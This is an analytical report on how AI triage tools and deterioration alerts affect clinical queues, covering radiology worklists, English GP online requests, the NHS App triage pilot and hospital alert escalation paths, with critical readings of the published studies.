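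Another early study fits the prediction that priority helps most where waits are long. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, analysed 8,723 head scans at the University of Chicago. Radiologists opened flagged outpatient scans about ten hours sooner than unflagged ones, and flagged inpatient scans 38 minutes sooner. The difference was not significant for emergency scans, which radiologists already treat as urgent. These gaps overstate the benefit because Ginat compared flagged scans with unflagged ones. In the worked case at eight scans an hour, that comparison gives a saving of 21 minutes instead of the true 19, and the overstatement grows as the software flags more scans.

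A later review by Momin and colleagues covers 38 studies of AI worklists. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the review's main result, that reordering the list cut the time to a report by 43.7% and notices alone cut it by 7.6%. A hospital can't use these percentages to work out how many minutes it would save, because they are pooled from services with very different queues, but the advantage of reordering matches the Texas result. Reordering may not lead to earlier treatment, though. In the LungIMPACT trial, it sped up X-ray reports but not diagnoses.

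Some newer systems both sort the queue and help write the reports. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, tested one in Singapore. Eight radiologists first reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays in an order set by AI, with AI-drafted findings. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82.

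Sorting cannot explain most of that saving. It only moves waiting time from some patients to others, yet normal X-rays, which went to the back of the queue, also finished about 89% sooner. The median time a radiologist spent on one X-ray fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. Times were measured from the start of the reporting session, not from when the X-ray was taken, so the 794 minutes saved are not minutes that patients would have waited.

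Shortening readings helps much more than sorting in the worked case too. If the radiologist with eight scans an hour took five minutes for each instead of six, the average wait would fall from 24 minutes to ten for everybody, including patients whose bleeds the software missed. But she might read faster by checking less. In Singapore, the median reading time for a normal X-ray was 12 seconds with the AI. Radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 47% of cases, so they weren't just approving drafts, but they added a finding the AI had missed in only 3%. The study didn't measure accuracy, so we don't know whether they should have added more.

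An AI system's accuracy can also vary with the time of day. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a system for emergency head scans performed somewhat worse during night shifts. If a hospital also has fewer radiologists at night, its AI misses more patients when a missed patient waits longest. Such a hospital should measure sensitivity and waiting times separately for night shifts.

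### Several AI tools on one list

The FDA has cleared more than 87 AI products that sort medical images, most of which look for a single condition. Hospitals have started to run several at once, and each tool moves its own patients up the queue. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) of the FDA present free software they built to predict the combined effect on wait times. When a radiologist finishes the current scan before starting a more urgent one, their framework uses the same queueing formulas as the worked case above, extended to more than two priority levels.

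Their main example is a list of brain scans with three urgent conditions: stroke caused by a blocked large artery, subdural bleeding and subarachnoid bleeding. The two kinds of bleeding occur between different layers of the brain's coverings. One AI tool looks for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeds, but none looks for subarachnoid bleeds. The team took the tools' accuracy from FDA-cleared products, which detect 92% to 94% of cases and give false alarms in 7% to 9% of patients without the condition. Each reading takes 30 minutes on average.

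With those inputs and a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, the formulas give these average waits:

| Condition | No AI | Artery tool only | Both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 120 minutes | 33 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Subdural bleed | 120 minutes | 126 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Subarachnoid bleed | 120 minutes | 126 minutes | 139 minutes |

The second tool greatly shortens the wait for patients with subdural bleeds but adds five minutes for those with blocked arteries. Patients with subarachnoid bleeds wait 19 minutes longer than they would without any AI, and would wait even longer if the subdural tool didn't flag a few of them by mistake. An evaluation that followed only the two conditions with tools would have judged both tools successful and missed the harm to patients with subarachnoid bleeds.

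The example is somewhat artificial because Mastrianni and colleagues gave the subdural tool the average accuracy of products designed to detect brain haemorrhage in general, and such a product would probably flag many subarachnoid bleeds as well. The result applies better to urgent conditions that no installed tool is designed to detect, and every mixed list contains some of these.

A hospital with several tools also has to decide whether to give all flags equal priority. Mastrianni and colleagues compare a single fast lane for every flagged scan with a ranking that puts blocked arteries ahead of bleeds. In the example, ranking saves patients with blocked arteries four more minutes than the single lane does, while those with subdural bleeds wait about one minute longer. Patients whose condition no tool covers stay at the back either way. Ranking also makes false alarms more harmful for the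 lower ranks, because every patient the top tool flags by mistake goes ahead of people with real bleeds.

Each tool's threshold therefore affects patients whom that tool never examines. In the simulation, when the artery tool worked alone and the radiologist stopped reading other scans to take flagged ones, the time saved for patients with blocked arteries peaked at a false alarm rate of about 20%. Above that rate, more false alarms reduced the time saved and raised the delay for patients with subdural bleeds from under 15 minutes to about 50. If a department lets each vendor choose its own threshold, nobody weighs these effects against each other.

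The formulas and the simulation agree closely, which shows that the software calculates correctly but not that a real department behaves this way. No hospital has confirmed the results for several tools, although an earlier version for one tool matched clinical data. The model also assumes a steady rate of arrivals and, in these examples, one radiologist, which makes both time savings and delays as large as possible. Baruah and Rathore (2026), in *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact*, simulated another option, ordering head scans by their estimated probability of a bleed instead of a yes-or-no flag. They found large time savings for patients with bleeds and little delay for the others, but their list had only one target condition.

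### Online requests to English general practices

These formulas don't hold during overload. If 11 scans an hour reach a radiologist who can read 10, the backlog grows by one scan an hour. Sorting can then protect the flagged cases only by making the rest wait longer and longer.

General practices in England have argued about this problem since 1 October 2025, when the government began requiring them to keep online request forms open throughout core hours, 8am to 6.30pm on weekdays. Many had previously closed their forms once they had all the requests they could handle. The requirement covers non-urgent appointment requests, medication queries and administrative requests, according to Government Technology's *Online NHS consultation requests soar*. Patients are supposed to report urgent problems by telephone or in person.

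Requests were already rising fast. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, give 2.7 million for October 2023 and 8.3 million for October 2025, which they call a peak. The number was higher in February 2026, when practices received 8.6 million requests, 5.6 million of them clinical, according to NHS England (2026), which runs the NHS in England. Pulse's *GPs deliver another record number of appointments, NHSE figures show* reports that this was a record and 85% more than a year earlier. NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, May 2026* (2026) gives 8.0 million for May. Several software suppliers send incomplete data, so small changes from month to month mean little.

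The February figure is roughly 71 requests per practice per day, spread over about 6,000 practices and 20 working days. If a member of staff needs three minutes to read and sort each request, sorting alone takes more than three and a half hours a day.

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' professional association and trade union, surveyed practices soon after the change, and 1,341 replied, 22% of all practices in England. In *Survey of GP practices in England reveals over half of practices reporting* (2025), the BMA reports that 73% had to change how they worked, 42% had cut face-to-face appointments, and 70% had received medically inappropriate requests, mostly urgent problems filed as routine.

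Respondents described patients reporting low blood pressure, a racing heart and breathlessness on the form meant for administrative queries. Some patients changed their answers and resubmitted the form after the software turned them away as urgent. Others asked for a sick note and mentioned a serious decline in their mental health. One request came in at 6.20pm, ten minutes before closing, from a patient with a high fever who was breathless, bedbound and unable to move. An ambulance took the patient to hospital to be treated for sepsis.

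The form asks patients to judge their own urgency. Patients who mark an urgent problem as "routine" make the same queueing error as an AI that misses a bleed, because their requests join the slow queue, which is slowest on the days when the practice is overloaded. Requests that arrive late in the day may also wait too long. If a request arrives at 6.20pm behind 30 others, and two staff each spend three minutes per request, nobody will open it until 7.05pm, by which time the staff may have gone home.

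The survey is good evidence that such cases happen but weak evidence of how common they are. The BMA was in dispute with the government over this change, and practices with complaints had more reason to reply. The percentages are also hard to interpret. The press release says that "over half (55%) of these practices" had seen a negative effect on patient care, right after sentences about the 42% that cut appointments and the 45% "of these practices" that redeployed staff. If "these practices" means all respondents, 55% is about 740 practices. If it means only those that cut appointments, it is about 310, or 23% of respondents. The survey also relied on practices' impressions and did not count delayed diagnoses or compare them with the period before October.

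The dispute has since widened to funding and the 2026 contract. In September, *Extra £50 per patient would ‘regain’ ground lost to inflation* (Pye, 2026) reported that the BMA had postponed further action to negotiate. *GPs to escalate fight against Labour cuts* (Workers Revolutionary Party, 2026), an article in a party newspaper that opposes the government, reported that by early December the union thought the talks had made too little progress, and general practitioners (GPs) planned new action by 7 January.

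### Whether better triage would answer both sides

The government wanted to end the "8am scramble", in which patients all phone at opening time to compete for the day's appointments. Patients who can send a request online at any hour don't have to queue on the phone at work or give up after forty minutes. Digital Health's *Online GP consultation submissions rise to 6.5m a month* (2025) reports that Wes Streeting, then health secretary, urged "lagging" practices to give patients the service they deserve. By then, online forms had become the most popular way to contact a practice.

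A column in HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, argues that both sides misunderstand the problem. It proposes that a practice collect every request online, have a GP or trained colleague sort them all, and match each to the right kind of reply. Many patients would then get a quick answer without an appointment, and the urgent ones would stand out. The column also argues that closing the online form doesn't remove risk, because a patient who gives up on the phone is just as ill as before and the GP no longer knows about it.

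The column blames failures on bad software and on practices that install it without changing how they work. It prefers short forms that staff read to long questionnaires that feed an algorithm. Some evidence supports this. Ge and Clarke (2024), in *The Use of Online Consultation Systems and Patient Experience of Primary Care*, analysed 287,194 replies to a 2022 patient survey. Among practices with longer forms and varying ways of handling them, patients at those that used the system heavily had about 20% lower odds of reporting a good overall experience than patients at light users. Among practices with a short free-text form and a single built-in way of handling requests, heavy users did better than light users.

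Only 170 practices used the short form, compared with 2,423 that used the longer one, and they may have been better organised to begin with. The survey measured patients' experience, not whether practices caught urgent problems in time. The column's claim that research doesn't support the BMA's fear of being swamped now looks weaker. *Online Consultations in English General Practice*, an independent analysis of NHS data up to February 2026, finds that the 8am rush of phone calls eases, but total morning demand rises and patients are less satisfied.

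Good triage addresses the BMA's concern about urgent requests only if somebody reads them soon after they arrive, and its concern about workload only if sorting and replying take less staff time than the appointments they replace. A practice that meets neither condition will not get through its queue, even if it puts patients in a sensible order.

### Four ways to handle overload

A practice or hospital should decide how to respond to overload before it happens, because staff with 70 unread requests have no time to debate what to do. The BMA asks for the right to suspend online requests when demand threatens safe care, while keeping phones and reception desks open. It also asks for more staff to handle requests after 6.30pm. NHS England is introducing AI that sends some patients elsewhere.

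| Rule | Effect on the queue | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend online requests | The backlog stops growing | Patients with urgent problems stay silent |
| Divert patients to the telephone | Staff hear urgent problems directly | The wait moves to the phone line |
| Add staff | Everybody waits less | Other work loses those staff |
| Let AI redirect patients | Fewer cases reach staff | Nobody sees the patients it sends away wrongly |

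Suspending requests is the quickest remedy and the easiest to misuse, because a practice can make its list look safe by closing it every day at noon. It is defensible only if patients have another staffed route, such as the telephone. As one of the BMA's respondents pointed out, a receptionist who hears that a caller is struggling to breathe can act at once. But a call occupies a member of staff for its whole length, whereas several written requests can wait while someone scans them for danger signs. The practice also needs an exception for patients who are deaf or cannot call from work, because written requests are their best route.

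Adding staff shortens waits more than intuition suggests. In the worked case at 9.5 scans an hour, a second radiologist sharing the list would cut the average wait from 114 minutes to less than two minutes. Each radiologist would be idle more than half the time, so few hospitals would employ both all day. A better arrangement is a named person who does other work and joins the queue when it passes a set length. In general practice, that person is often taken from patient care. If a GP cancels ten appointments to sort requests, the delay shifts to the patients who had those appointments.

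The rule needs a trigger that staff can see on a screen. Suppose two people each take three minutes to sort a request, and 20 requests arrive an hour. Between 5pm and 6.30pm they can handle 60 requests and 30 new ones will arrive, so they can finish only if no more than 30 are waiting at 5pm. If 45 are waiting, the practice knows at 5pm that it will leave about 15 unread, and it can call in help or switch the form to telephone only for the last hour. Somebody could also spend half a minute checking each request as it arrives, only for danger signs, though no trial has tested this arrangement. At 20 requests an hour the check would take ten minutes of each hour, and it might have picked up the 6.20pm sepsis request before the practice closed.

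AI that redirects patients reduces the number of cases in the queue, so it can shorten waits much more than a priority flag, which only changes the order. If it safely handled one in five of the 9.5 scans an hour, the average wait would drop from 114 minutes to 19. Its errors are also worse, because a patient wrongly sent to a pharmacy leaves the queue altogether, while one whom a sorting tool misses waits longer but still reaches a person. Redirected patients therefore need an easy way back to the practice, and their outcomes need to be checked.

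### The NHS App triage pilot

The largest planned use of redirection in England is an AI tool in the NHS App called My NHS GP. It asks patients questions that adapt to their answers, then directs them to a GP appointment, pharmacy, emergency department, community service or self-care, or passes the information to clinicians who decide on priority. In July 2026 NHS England announced in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* that more than 200,000 patients would have the tool within a year and all users of the app would have it by April 2028.

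The announcement is based on a pilot at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients at four sites. The number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%, and patients remained as satisfied as before. Ragu Rajan, a doctor at the practice, said the tool had given clinicians back the time to use their judgement, rather than replacing it.

Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether they had simply moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice's total workload fell. Suppose a practice used to get 100 calls and 50 online requests a day and now gets 71 calls and 90 requests. Its phone queue is shorter, but it has 11 more contacts a day to deal with.

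A small fall in calls can shorten a phone queue considerably. If one receptionist is on the phone 90% of the time and calls come in at random, about 3.5% fewer calls would shorten the average queue by 29%. Patients would notice and rightly welcome this, but the practice would have saved very little work, so a 29% shorter queue can't show that the tool reduces demand.

The published results don't cover safety either. A useful report would say how many patients the tool sent to a pharmacy or to self-care, and how many of those contacted the practice again, went to an emergency department or entered hospital within a week. It would also say how long urgent requests waited before a clinician opened them, including requests sent in the last hour of the day. Research elsewhere doesn't provide this evidence. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI triage, none of which used data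 from real patients in general practice.

Uptake will also affect the result. In a Health Foundation survey cited by Pulse, 49% of people said they would be willing to use the tool. Those who aren't will keep telephoning, which NHS England has promised they can do. If the app's users are mostly younger and healthier, it will remove the easier requests, and the average phone call will become longer and more serious. A practice that cut its reception staff because the queue had shrunk by 29% would then be overloaded again, and the patients who most need to get through would be left waiting on the phone.

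## Choosing who receives an alert and what happens if nobody answers

Putting cases in the right order helps only if somebody reads them. A deterioration alert usually goes to one phone or screen, and the person meant to answer may be washing a patient, on a break or unaware that the alert is theirs. A hospital has to decide who gets each alert first, and who gets it next if that person doesn't respond.

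The alert about the woman on the surgical ward went to her own nurse, who was close to the bed but busy with another patient. It could have gone to a nurse in another building, who would have read the woman's record and phoned the hospital if the alert looked serious. It could also have gone straight to the rapid response team, who can start treatment but have never met her and would also have to deal with all the false alarms.

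### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which runs 21 hospitals, screens alerts remotely through its Advance Alert Monitor programme. During a pilot at two hospitals, ward clinicians could see the risk scores themselves. Before extending the programme, Kaiser Permanente stopped showing them the scores and had a remote nurse screen the alerts first, to spare ward staff from alert fatigue (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*).

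*Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), sets out what happens to each alert:

1. Every hour, software updates each ward patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. A risk of 8% or more triggers an alert.
2. A remote nurse reads the patient's record. If it confirms the concern, she calls the response nurse, a member of that hospital's rapid response team who has no regular patients of her own.
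3. The response nurse assesses the patient and goes over the treatment plan with the hospital doctor. She has three hours from the alert to do this and record it.
4. The clinical team agrees on a plan with the patient and family, which may mean intensive care or, if the patient prefers, palliative care.
5. The remote nurse checks the record later to make sure that all this happened.

Response nurses have consistently followed these rules more than 90% of the time. The programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or 44 a day, which is about two per hospital. At 90% compliance, a hospital would have a late or unrecorded response about every five days. The remote nurse's final check provides a chance to catch these lapses.

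Kaiser Permanente decided that each hospital needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time response nurses. At 40 hours each, they work 168 hours a week, which is just enough to keep one nurse on duty around the clock, with no allowance for holidays, sickness or training. If each nurse is away for five weeks a year, the hospital needs the equivalent of about 4.6 full-time nurses.

Two alerts a day from one hospital don't fill a nurse's time, and the response nurses also visit other high-risk patients. The remote post makes sense only if many hospitals share it. If reading a record takes 15 minutes, one hospital's alerts take half an hour a day to review, and those from all 21 hospitals take 11 hours.

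Kaiser Permanente can allow three hours for a response, compared with fifteen minutes for the doctor on the surgical ward, because its software predicts deterioration up to 12 hours ahead. A patient who gets worse just after an hourly calculation may wait up to an hour for the next one and another three for a response, which leaves eight hours for treatment if the collapse comes at the end of the 12. But it may come much sooner. If collapses were spread evenly over the 12 hours after an alert, a quarter would come before the three-hour limit. The limit is therefore safe only as a maximum, and the remote nurse has to tell the response nurse which patients can't wait that long.

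### What the Kaiser Permanente results can show

Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated the programme as it spread to the 19 hospitals outside the pilot. Each hospital belonged to the comparison group until its start date and to the intervention group afterwards. For the comparison group, the researchers used old records to work out which patients would have set off an alert. (AHRQ's summary describes the two pilot hospitals as the intervention group, but the main analysis left them out.)

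Among patients who reached the threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days with the programme and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

Practical and geographic reasons determined the order in which most of the hospitals started. The researchers randomised the order of only the first three, which supplied nearly half of the hospital stays in the intervention group. They found no consistent change in treatment or monitoring that could explain the lower mortality, and could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture. Mortality hardly changed among patients who never reached the threshold, which is some evidence against a general improvement in care. But those patients also went to intensive care slightly less often, so something besides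 the alerts may have been changing.

The software catches only 49% of the patients who deteriorate, so ward staff have to spot the rest without a score to look at. A ward nurse who believes a remote colleague is watching every patient may be slower to call for help. A hospital that copies this arrangement should tell its ward staff that a patient may be deteriorating even if the remote nurse hasn't called.

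### Sending alerts straight to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index directly to its rapid response team. The index is a score from 0 to 100 built into Epic's medical records software. When a patient scores 60 or more, team members get a text message with the main reason for the alert, Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024. The planning committee chose to alert the team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's doctor to limit nurses' and doctors' workload and avoid delays.

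The results appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026 and cover 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system. The share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The response team may well have reached patients sooner and saved lives, but this before-and-after comparison can't show how much the choice of recipient contributed, because the hospitals also trained their staff, raised awareness of deterioration and added alerts to the medical record. Deaths might have fallen just as much if the group had done the same training and sent its messages to ward nurses instead.

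The size of the improvement also suggests that it had several causes. For every 100 stays, there were about 12 more response calls and 4.5 fewer deaths. If the calls alone explained the difference, more than one in three of the extra calls would have prevented a death, which is hard to believe. Part of the fall in deaths came from differences between the patients in the two periods, since adjusting for the patients' risk shrank the reduction in the odds of death from 24% to 18%.

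Training may change which patients count as high-risk. If nurses start measuring vital signs more often, the software can flag milder cases it used to miss, and the death rate among flagged patients falls even if care does not improve. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* quotes Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, who credits "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

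A randomised trial can isolate the effect of the message. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis that sent alerts about some patients to the rapid response team and hid the alerts about others. In the alert group, 17.8% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% in the other group. Deaths did not fall either, although patients in the alert group went home somewhat sooner. The trial had only 571 patients, so it could have missed a moderate reduction in deaths, and the software is now old. Still, the result is a reason not to credit the whole improvement in New Jersey to the text messages.

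Duke University Hospital initially sent alerts from an automated warning score to ward nurses. The score caused significant alarm fatigue without reducing deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. Since May 2025, a newer system has instead paged the charge nurse of a dedicated response team about nine times a day.

At Duke's hospital in Raleigh, the nurse who gets the page reads the record and briefly assesses the patient. If the patient is actively deteriorating, she calls the rapid response team. If she is only concerned, she tells the doctor and the bedside nurse. Either way, she adds the patient to her rounds for the next 24 hours. Duke changed both the score and who receives the alert, so even if outcomes improved, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

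### Alerting the ward team

Stanford Hospital used the same Epic index as RWJBarnabas but alerted the patient's own nurse and physician when the score reached 65. The alert prompted them to meet briefly, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps, but it did not require any particular treatment.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated this on four general medical units using regression discontinuity. Only a score of 65 or more sets off an alert, but a patient whose score peaks at 64 is much like one whose score peaks at 66. Comparing patients just below and just above the threshold therefore comes close to comparing randomly chosen groups.

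The alert reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points, but this estimate applies only to patients who score around the threshold of 65. Escalations included rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. The confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. There was no clear change in deaths.

Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, while RWJBarnabas treated more calls as a sign that the system was working. Both views make sense. If the ward team treats a patient early, nobody needs to call for help. But calls can also fall because staff have just discussed the patient and feel they have the problem under control. The reduction in bad outcomes at Stanford seems to have come more from fewer transfers to intensive care than from fewer calls, which makes the second explanation less likely. The separate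 figures for transfers and calls are too uncertain to settle it.

The ward route is also difficult in practice because the nurse and physician who are supposed to meet may be several floors apart when the alert comes. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, a study protocol from the same hospital, notes that nurses spend most of the day on one unit while physicians move between many.

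CONCERN, another system for ward staff, shows everyone on a patient's team a green, yellow or red icon in their list of patients, without interrupting them. It estimates risk from how often nurses check a patient and what they write, because nurses check and write more when they are worried. In the *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units at four US hospitals to show the icon or work as usual. The hospitals didn't change their rules on when to call for help.

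Across 60,893 hospital stays, patients on units with the icon had a 35.6% lower risk of death. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti attributes the benefit to making nurses' "expert instincts visible to the entire care team". On that view, doctors mainly learn from the icon what nurses already suspect.

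Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the results from Kaiser Permanente or RWJBarnabas, but the death rates are hard to interpret. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9% on units with the icon, perhaps because staff acted sooner. The analysis described in the 2024 preprint stops at each patient's first serious event, so a patient who had an unplanned transfer and then died in intensive care would seem to count as a transfer rather than a death. If the icon led to more transfers, some deaths may not have been counted, and it is unclear how much of the difference in death rates this explains.

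### When answering is optional

Staff at Inha University Hospital in South Korea could decide whether to act on alerts from DeepCARS, software that predicts cardiac arrest. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,906 admissions in 2023 in which DeepCARS raised an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of these patients within 24 hours.

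| | Staff responded | No response within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 1,409 | 1,497 |
| Cardiac arrest on the ward | 15 (1.06%) | 31 (2.07%) |
| Death in hospital | 24 (1.70%) | 41 (2.74%) |

The comparison does not establish that answering an alert halves the risk of cardiac arrest. Patients were grouped by what staff did, so it is open to the same confounding as the TREWS sepsis study. The response team worked only from 7am to 6pm on weekdays, and many patients without a response had been admitted outside those hours, when fewer staff were around. Patients without a response were also older and had worse vital signs on admission. However, the patients who got a response had slightly worse warning scores when the alert came, which would bias the comparison the other way and make responding look less useful than it was.

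Timing creates another bias. Patients enter the response group only if they get through the hours before somebody acts, and those hours may be the most dangerous. If an alert comes at 03:00, a doctor plans to visit at 05:00 and the patient's heart stops at 04:00, that patient would probably count as having had no response. Moving eight cardiac arrests from one group to the other would erase the difference between the groups.

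The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, department, admission scores and other factors. They did not adjust for patients' other illnesses because they could not collect the data. Some of them work for VUNO, which makes the software. A randomised trial at several hospitals is under way.

More than half of the alerts led to no reassessment or treatment within 24 hours. In some of those cases, not acting was no doubt right. But unless staff have to record a reason, a hospital can't tell whether they decided not to act or missed the alert.

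### Matching the route to the lead time

None of these studies compared one route with another, and their results don't put the routes in order.

| Hospital or system | Who got the alert | Deaths | Calls and intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse | 16% lower risk | 9% lower risk of intensive care |
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | 18% lower odds | More calls, no significant rise in intensive care |
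| Barnes-Jewish | Rapid response team | No reduction | No reduction in intensive care |
| Stanford | Nurse and physician | No clear change | Fewer calls, transfers and arrests combined |
| CONCERN | Whole ward team | 36% lower risk | 25% higher risk of unplanned intensive care |

A better basis for choosing is how much warning the score gives. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared several scores on 362,926 patient encounters. At the high-risk threshold, the median lead time was one hour for the Epic index, eight hours for NEWS, which nurses can work out by hand, and 11 hours for an AI score called eCART.

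If half the patients deteriorated within an hour of the alert, Kaiser Permanente's three-hour limit would be far too long. A hospital whose score gives this little warning should send alerts directly to someone who can go to the bedside immediately. With 11 hours' warning, a remote nurse has time to read the record first, and an icon that staff notice a few times per shift may be enough. Lead time depends on the alert threshold and the patients, so a hospital should measure its own before it sets a limit. Stanford, for example, validated the Epic index for warnings six to 18 hours ahead.

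### A model escalation path

The following path is for a ward at night with a score that gives a few hours' warning. The time limits are illustrative.

| Step | Who | Time limit | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the alert | The patient's nurse | 10 minutes | It passes to the nurse in charge |
| Accept it as deputy | The nurse in charge, named on the shift list | 5 minutes | The response nurse goes to the bed |
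| Examine the patient and record a decision | Whoever accepted the alert | 20 minutes | The response nurse goes to the bed |
| Answer a call for help | The doctor on duty | 15 minutes | The rapid response team goes to the bed |
| Reach the bed | The rapid response team | 15 minutes | The switchboard calls the senior intensive care doctor |

*Acknowledgement* here means that a person accepts responsibility for going to the patient. A "read" receipt shows only that somebody opened the message. Accepting the alert should also start the next time limit, because a nurse can accept in good faith and then get called to another bed. Kaiser Permanente applies the same principle when it measures whether the response nurse recorded an assessment in time, rather than whether she answered the phone.

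A hospital can test a path on paper by adding up the longest delays it allows. Suppose the patient's nurse doesn't respond, the nurse in charge accepts at the last moment and uses the full 20 minutes, the doctor doesn't answer, and the team takes 15 minutes to arrive. That takes 65 minutes, or 95 with another 30 for the drugs. For the woman on the surgical ward, whose alert came at 02:00, treatment would start at 03:35, with 25 minutes to spare.

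Treatment also started at 03:35 in the original case, but only because the nurse, who had no time limit for reading the message, happened to see it after 25 minutes. If she had been busy for another half hour, the antibiotics would have started at 04:05, which would have been too late even though the doctor's timeout worked.

The deputy has to be a particular person on each shift. An alert sent to "the ward team" reaches six phones, and each nurse can reasonably assume that one of the other five is dealing with it. Adding more people to the path also helps less than it seems to. If three people are each unavailable a fifth of the time and their absences are unrelated, all three are unavailable at the same time less than 1% of the time. But a cardiac arrest in the next bed occupies the nurse, the nurse in charge, the doctor and the response team at once, so the last person on the path should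 be someone who would not attend that arrest.

Some patients should skip the early steps of escalation. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* describes a system in Queensland, Australia, in which a low score leads to more frequent measurements and the highest scores bring the medical emergency team immediately. One extremely abnormal vital sign can also raise the level of response. Any nurse who is worried should be able to raise it too, whatever the score.

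### Pausing repeat alerts

Duke's software updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes. If every update above the threshold set off a page, a patient who stayed above it for a day would set off 72. After each page, Duke blocks further pages about that patient for six hours, which reduces the 72 to four. The pause was originally four hours, and Duke lengthened it with the help of the nurses who receive the pages.

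If the pause in alerts begins when the page is sent and the nurse's phone is dead, the patient could go six hours without another alert. In the model path, the pause begins only after somebody has examined the patient and recorded a decision. The examiner also chooses when the pause ends. "Measure again at 04:00" is a better instruction than a standard six hours because it reflects how the patient looked during the examination.

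Repeat alerts can also be a sign that a patient is getting worse. In *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System*, more than ten alerts in a day occurred mainly in patients who deteriorated and went to intensive care. The software should therefore keep scoring the patient during the pause and include the number of blocked alerts in its next message. A single dangerous measurement or a sharp rise in the score should end the pause immediately. Nobody has established how large that rise should be, so a hospital has to choose a figure based on its own past cases.

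### Covering nights and weekends

The Korean response team was on duty for at most 55 of the 168 hours in a week. If alerts come evenly through the week, at least two out of three arrive when the team is off duty. A hospital with such a team needs a separate escalation path for those hours, with different people to alert and probably longer time limits. If those limits exceed the time window, the hospital has a staffing problem that better software won't solve.

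A small hospital can share a remote nurse with other hospitals, or send the alerts to a senior nurse who already covers the whole site, if she can leave her other work. Kaiser Permanente's response nurses have no regular patients so that they are free to respond. A remote nurse can read a patient's record, but the hospital still needs somebody on site for tasks such as examining a wound.

Alerts also get lost when shifts change. If the day shift starts at 07:00, an alert at 06:55 may reach a night nurse who is already giving her handover, and she may then go home with the only phone that shows it. The software should choose recipients from the current staff list and pass any alert still open at the end of a shift to a named person on the next one.

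### AI models as a filter before the nurse

A hospital could use AI instead of a remote nurse to screen alerts. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose several layers of language models. Cheap models sort the incoming material by topic, mid-priced ones look for possible problems, and the most capable ones examine only the risky or ambiguous cases. People see what is still unresolved or high-risk. Zabolotnii and colleagues argue that sending everything a mid-priced model flags directly to people would swamp them with false alarms. They don't report a trial of this design with patients.

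Filtering alerts could save staff a lot of time. In the earlier example of a rare problem, software raised 107 alerts per 1,000 patients, of which eight were real. Suppose a filter keeps 95% of the real alerts and removes 80% of the false ones. Staff would then see about 27 alerts, and more than a quarter would be real, compared with one in thirteen before. At ten minutes per alert, the work would fall from nearly 18 hours to less than five.

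The filter also removes one real alert in twenty, a loss that is harder to see. The share of sick patients whose alerts reach a nurse falls from 80% to 76%. With three such filters in a row, each passing 95% of the real alerts it receives, the share falls to 69%. The nurses notice that their alerts have become much more reliable, so they may trust the system more even though it now misses more patients.

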